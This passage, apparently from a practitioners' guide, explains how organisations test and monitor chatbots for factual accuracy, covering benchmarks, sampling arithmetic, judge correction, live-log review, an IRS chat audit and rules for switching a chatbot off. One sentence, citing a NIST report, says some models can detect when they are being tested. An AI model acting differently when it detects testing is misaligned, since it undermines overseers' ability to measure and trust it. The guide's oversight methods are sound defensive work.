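A content filter checks text for hateful, sexual or violent language and similar material. It will pass both "You have 60 days to report the error" and "You have 120 days to report the error", because the two sentences are equally polite and neither shows which is true. It would also have passed the New York chatbot's advice that employers could take their workers' tips.

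Filters miss most misinformation even when the user asks for it directly. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested ShieldGemma-27B, a Google safety classifier, on misinformation prompts in eight languages. The classifier marked 6% of the English prompts as unsafe and none of those in Igbo. Filters have even less to detect when a customer asks about a deadline and gets a false answer, because neither the question nor the answer is meant to cause harm.

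Catching a wrong deadline requires checking each claim against the bank's current rules, which a content filter doesn't do. A vendor's statement that its chatbot has a content filter is therefore not evidence that the chatbot's answers are true.

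## Measuring accuracy before and after launch

To find out how often its chatbot is wrong, a deployer must check the chatbot's answers to customers' questions against the correct rules. The checks have to continue after launch because the questions, the documents and the model change.

### Building the test

The best test questions are those people have already asked in chats, emails, phone calls and searches on the organisation's website. Staff should remove personal details but leave spelling mistakes, missing facts and false assumptions uncorrected, because these cause many of the chatbot's errors.

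Staff then sort the questions by how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose a benefits office gets 10,000 questions a month, 9,000 about opening hours and forms and 1,000 about eligibility. A random sample of 385 would contain only about 38 on eligibility, so the office should test several hundred of each kind and report two scores. If the chatbot gets 98% of the simple questions and 80% of the eligibility questions right, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%, even though it answers one in five eligibility questions wrongly.

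Experts on the rules write a reference answer for each question, listing the facts a reply must contain, the mistakes that would count as severe, and whether the chatbot should answer, ask for more information or decline. For the mother who works 10 hours a week, the reference answer would include the exemption for people on a carer's benefit and mark a plain "no" as severe. Each reference answer also needs a date and a link to its source page, so staff can find the affected questions when the page changes.

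Alaska's state courts found that measuring accuracy takes a lot of work when they built a chatbot for people settling a dead relative's estate. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, the team wrote 91 questions, put each to the chatbot, recorded the replies and judged their accuracy and clarity. The developer then improved the chatbot, and the team tested it again. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that early versions suggested looking for legal help through the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although the state has no law school.

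People had to review every answer, which took too long with 91 questions, so the team cut the list to 16 (15 according to the podcast). The team kept some questions the chatbot had got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones that users would probably ask often. The project was planned for three months but took more than 15 months.

A short list like this works well as a quick check after each change, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. Even if the chatbot answers all 16 questions correctly, its error rate on similar questions could be as high as 17%. The developer had also been using these same questions to improve the chatbot, so a deployer should keep a second set that the developer never sees. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, also uses private datasets, because published test questions can end up in a model's training data.

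### Scoring a long answer

Experts can mark a short reply as right, partly right, wrong or declined. A long reply may contain a dozen claims, some true and some false, so several benchmarks split it up and check each claim. One of them is CitizenQuery-UK, the set of questions about British government services by Majithia and colleagues. It uses a score called F1@K, which combines two measures:

- Precision is the number of supported claims divided by all the claims in the reply.
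- Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number of facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1.

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer has 8 facts, and the chatbot's reply makes 12 claims, of which the reference supports 7. Precision is 7/12 = 0.58, recall is 7/8 = 0.88, and the F1 score is 0.70. The remaining five claims lower the score whether they are false or merely absent from the reference.

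The score gives every fact the same weight, so a missing link lowers it as much as a missing deadline. Recall also depends on how many claims the reference supports, not on which facts those claims cover. For example, a reference might contain three facts about the childcare grant: the 16-hour rule, the same rule for partners, and the exemption for people on a carer's benefit. A reply could state the 16-hour rule, repeat it in other words and add the rule for partners. If the judge accepts all three claims, the reply scores a perfect 1.0 without mentioning the exemption. Human reviewers found that repeated claims were rare in CitizenQuery-UK, but a deployer should still check separately for facts that a reply must include.

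### CitizenQuery-UK

CitizenQuery-UK has 22,066 pairs of questions and answers. Majithia and colleagues collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions from them in the voices of invented people of different ages, incomes, education levels and parts of the UK. They based the style of the questions on real posts in online forums, mainly Reddit. The same model wrote the reference answers from the pages.

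They tested 11 models on these questions. Seven models got 7,355 questions each, and the four ChatGPT models got 500. These are the results when the models saw no example answers first:

| Model | Declined | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.4% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 |
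| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.2% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.2% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.6% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 8.5 |
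| Kimi K2 | 1.4% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 |

The models almost never declined to answer, and even the low refusal rates measured may be too high, because the program that detected refusals wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150. The models' answers were also much longer than the reference answers. Most models wrote less when the researchers first showed them three example answers, but five of the six that did so also scored lower. Telling a chatbot to be concise therefore doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

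These scores are weak evidence of how a finished government chatbot would perform. The models answered from memory, but a service chatbot would normally retrieve the relevant page. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The questions are also synthetic, and real people may leave out more of the important facts.

The reference answers are another weak point. Majithia and colleagues treat each one as a perfect statement of the rule, but people checked only a sample of 100 pairs. One published example gives a refund time of "within 3 weeks", then adds that "it can take up to 10 days" if the user provides bank details. A model that gave the correct time could lose points for contradicting this muddled answer.

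The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 11 tested. The researchers report that its verdicts agreed closely with people's, but the results suggest it may have been lenient. If a typical reference has 8 facts, Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers made about 25 claims. To score 0.87, about 19 of those claims would need support from the 8 facts. This rough calculation from averages suggests that many claims repeated each other or that the judge accepted claims the reference did not support.

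### What an average hides

A chatbot that leaves a minor detail out of every answer can have the same average score as one that usually answers perfectly but is sometimes badly wrong. If the first scores 0.8 on every question, and the second scores 1.0 on 80% of questions and zero on the rest, both average 0.8, but only the second would badly mislead one person in five.

ChatGPT 5.2's results are closer to the second pattern. Given its median and the narrow spread of its middle scores, about three-quarters of its answers scored above 0.85. The worst quarter must have averaged less than 0.5 to bring the mean down to 0.81.

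Even these figures do not measure how the wrong answers would affect people, but the Open Data Institute, which led the research, gives some examples. GPT-OSS-20B was asked about Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. It answered that only the guardian of a child who has died qualifies, so someone who believed it would not claim. Llama 3.1 8B answered that adding a former partner's name to a birth certificate requires a court order, which could send a parent to court unnecessarily. Qwen3 32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

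The false statement about Guardian's Allowance might be one unsupported claim among 15, and it would lower the F1@K score no more than an unnecessary sentence about office hours would. A deployer should therefore count severe errors separately and have an expert read every one.

### Finding the cause of an error

*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests models that can search the web and identifies the step where each error occurred. Its multiple-choice questions cover government services in Canada, the United States and Australia. A language model drafted 4,354 questions from 576 official pages, and two experts checked each one, rejecting about 6% and leaving 4,097. If the same share of the unchecked pairs in CitizenQuery-UK were faulty, about 1,300 of them would be unusable.

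Each question has eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model has to choose all the correct options and no others. The best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78.3% right, give or take 1.3 points. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions. The models' average accuracy fell from 65.6% on national questions to 56.7% on local ones, so a city should not rely on a score from a test about national services. Newer models may do better.

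Staff can use the researchers' method of diagnosis on their own chatbot. They give the model the correct page, turn off search and ask the question again. If the answer is still wrong, the model has misunderstood the page. If it is now right, the log of the first attempt shows what happened:

| What the log shows | Cause | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not search | It relied on memory | Make the software search every time |
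| It searched but did not find the page | Retrieval failed | Improve the index or the search |
| It found the page but answered wrongly | It did not follow its source | Check the draft against the page |

The first two causes accounted for 34.5% and 37.6% of the errors. When the models were given the correct page for the questions they had failed, they got fewer than 5% wrong. But requiring a search is not enough, since DeepSeek V3.2 searched for nearly every question and got only 51% right. Every question in CIVI can be answered from a single page, so the method would not detect when a chatbot misses an exception on another page.

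### Why a ready-made benchmark is not enough

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, reviewed more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. They looked for tests with realistic public-sector tasks that depend on one another, as the steps of a real procedure do. They also wanted each test to report what the system costs to run and whether it works equally well for different groups.

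No benchmark met all of these conditions. The first screening left 640 papers, 518 of which tested agents. Of those 518, 308 used realistic tasks, 94 of these also linked the tasks into a process, and only eight of the 94 concerned the public sector. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness. Across all 518 papers, about 21% reported cost and 2% reported fairness.

A language model did most of the review's sorting, and it agreed poorly with human experts about which benchmarks tested a whole process. But it counted more benchmarks as doing so than the experts did, so it probably did not miss many suitable ones. The review covers agents, which carry out tasks, so it does not show that tests of plain question answering are equally poor. Its findings matter more to an office whose chatbot files a claim than to one whose chatbot only explains the form.

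The German benchmark compared 39 models on summarising, answering questions and identifying topics, as well as on hallucination, energy use and political values. No model was best at everything, and larger models were not reliably better. Dalerci and colleagues have often seen German public bodies choose a model because of media coverage or its country of origin. A published benchmark is a better basis for a shortlist, but deployers should use their own tests to make the final choice.

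### How many answers to check

If staff pick answers at random, the number they need for an estimate with 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected accuracy and m is the acceptable margin of error. For an accuracy of about 90% and a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 385. A margin of 1 point takes 3,458 answers. The number is almost the same whether the chatbot handles 20,000 conversations a month or two million.

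Severe errors are rarer, so reviewers need to check more answers to find them. If they find none in n answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Finding no severe errors in 1,000 answers is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 300 severe errors in 100,000 answers. Very small tests give only a rough estimate of accuracy. In the Canadian audit of Charlie, two of six answers were right, which is compatible with any accuracy from 4% to 78%.

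These ranges account only for chance in which answers were sampled. Using a model as the judge adds further errors. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the judge will accept 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5% of its answers, which is close to the true figure. But if accuracy then falls to 80%, the judge will accept 82%, so a 10-point drop will look like a 6.5-point drop.

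Staff can correct for the judge's errors by marking a sample of the same answers themselves to find out how often the judge accepts right and wrong ones. If it accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, they would subtract 30 percentage points from the share of answers the judge accepted and divide the result by 0.65, the difference between the two rates. This corrects the overall accuracy figure but does not identify which wrong answers the judge accepted, so experts still have to read the answers on subjects where a mistake could do serious harm.

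### Setting a standard and testing again

The deployer should write down its release standard before anyone sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever score the chatbot gets. For questions about eligibility, the benefits office might require that:

- the chatbot answers at least 93% of 385 questions correctly and completely, which makes it likely that its true accuracy is above 90%
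- experts find no severe error in 1,000 answers
- it declines no more than 5% of the questions it should be able to answer
- it meets the same standard in every language it offers

If the chatbot fails the test, the office has to fix the cause and test the chatbot on new questions, because passing the old ones would show only that the fix worked for those. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a poor version will pass by luck.

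Changing the model, system prompt, search settings or guardrails can change any answer, so staff need to run the full test after each such change. After editing one page, they can run only the questions linked to that page and a short core list like Alaska's. The Government Digital Service expects each change to GOV.UK Chat to improve at least one of six criteria, including completeness and consistency, without making another worse.

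Staff should give the old and new versions the same questions. If each version instead answers a separate random sample of 385 questions, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% could easily be due to chance. With the same questions, staff can focus on the answers that changed between right and wrong. Suppose 20 went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen only about four times in 1,000. The developer can also use the list of changed answers to find what to repair.

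### Checking live conversations

Tests before launch can't reproduce everything real users do. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, adds that some models can detect when someone is testing them. The researchers held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. They found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary, but few established methods for doing it. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents. It is still unclear how often to check a system and how much of the monitoring humans should do.

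A useful log contains the whole conversation with timestamps, the retrieved passages and their versions, the versions of the model and instructions, the guardrail results and any handover. Without the passages, staff can't tell whether the search or the model caused a mistake. Because the log may contain details of someone's health or debts, the deployer has to restrict access to it and decide when to delete it.

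Reviewers need two samples of these conversations. A random sample shows how often the chatbot is wrong. A risk-weighted sample includes more conversations with dangerous subjects, low confidence scores or repeated questions from the user, so reviewers find more errors for the same amount of work. It also makes the chatbot look less accurate than it is unless staff adjust the results for how the sample was chosen.

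Suppose the software marks 200 of 10,000 conversations as risky. Reviewers read all of these and find 40 errors. They also read 200 of the other 9,800 and find four. The raw error rate is 44 out of 400, or 11%. But each conversation in the second group represents 49, so the estimated total is 40 + (4 × 49) = 236 errors, or about 2.4% of all conversations.

Reviewers who read only a small sample of conversations can take a long time to find a rare error. If one dispute conversation in 500 contains a severe mistake, reviewers who read 50 a week will take ten weeks on average to find one. Reading 500 a week would cut that to about a week.

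Complaints can reveal problems sooner, but they come only from people who noticed that something was wrong. The deployer should put a "report this answer" button beside each reply and send the report, with the log, to someone who knows the rules. It should also ask call-centre staff to record when a caller mentions the chatbot, because a customer who phones to ask why there is no record of her dispute may not think of her call as a complaint about the chatbot.

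### The audit of US tax-collection chatbots

*Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (June 2026), an audit by the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), shows that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collected figures without checking them. The audit examined an automated chatbot and a live chat with staff, both run by the part of the IRS that deals with unpaid taxes and missing returns. The chatbot gave preprogrammed responses and did not use generative AI, so the audit provides no evidence about hallucinations.

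At the end of a chatbot session, users could answer two survey questions, including whether the information had helped. The chatbot then thanked them and said, "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." When the auditors asked for the results, officials said they neither collected nor reviewed the answers.

The auditors found faults by using the chatbot themselves. They tried 206 routes through its menus, and 29 produced responses that needed improvement, including broken links. They also typed in 53 keywords, and the chatbot failed to recognise or inadequately answered 44 of them, sometimes displaying programming code. The Spanish version had no box for typing a question. Anyone at the agency could have found most of these faults in the same way.

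The live chat figures were also unreliable. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed only three. The reports also contained 635,684 outcome codes for 613,056 chats. Managers knew that the totals did not match but had not investigated. The IRS had no performance measures for either service, yet it made live chat permanent in June 2025.

The definition of success was also generous. An employee could record a chat as "resolved or deflected" after referring the taxpayer to another part of the IRS. Managers left out people who gave up before reaching an employee. In the same data, the share of chats resolved was 58% without these people and 46% when the auditors included them. Neither percentage is reliable because the data contained errors, but the gap shows how much the choice of which chats to count can raise the reported rate.

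The IRS agreed with all nine recommendations in TIGTA (2026) and reported that it had fixed the links and inadequate responses. It has asked its supplier to let users type questions in the Spanish version, a recommendation that a public tracker lists as open.

### Correcting people who got a false answer

Repairing the chatbot does nothing for people it has already misled. Suppose a bank discovers on 1 June that, since an update on 10 May, its chatbot has told some customers they have 120 days to report a payment error instead of 60. The bank should then:

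1. Replace generated answers about disputes with approved text, before looking for the cause.
2. Search the logs since 10 May for the false deadline, including other wordings such as "four months", and have staff confirm the matches.
3. Contact each affected customer with the correct deadline and a direct way to report an error, starting with those whose 60 days are about to end.
4. Accept late reports from customers who relied on the false answer, and refund any fees it caused.
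5. Add the question to the test set and check whether the same fault affected other deadlines.

The message has to be specific enough that the customer knows the answer she got was wrong. "We have updated our information on disputes" is too vague. The bank should also post a correction in the chat window and on its disputes page for customers who did not sign in. Phone staff need the dates of the fault so that they don't turn away a customer for being late.

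### Deciding when to switch off

Rules for switching the chatbot off should also be ready before launch, because managers may be reluctant during an incident to admit that a public project has failed. A deployer can often switch off one subject and leave the rest running. A bank might adopt rules like these:

| Event | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm a severe false answer | Switch that subject to approved text |
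| Fewer than 85 of 100 randomly chosen answers in a week are right | Check 285 more within a day, and stop generated answers if accuracy is still below 85% |
| The search or the log stops working | Stop all generated answers |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Return to the tested version, or stop generated answers |
| Nobody is available for urgent handovers | Show fixed emergency instructions on the subjects that need them |

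The second rule includes another check because results from small samples vary by chance. A chatbot with a steady accuracy of 90% would get fewer than 85 out of 100 answers right in about 4% of weeks, or about twice a year. A confirmed severe error doesn't need another check because a single one shows that the chatbot can harm a customer in that way.

An employee on duty should be able to use the switch at night or on a weekend without asking a manager. Before launch, the bank has to test the switch and what customers see after it is used. An empty chat window could leave someone unable to report a fraud, so the replacement page needs a phone number, a dispute form and the main deadlines in approved text.

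Switching the chatbot back on should be harder than switching it off. Staff first have to find and fix the cause, then run the full test with new questions on the affected subject. Someone outside the team that built it should then approve the restart, and reviewers should read every conversation on that subject for the first few days.
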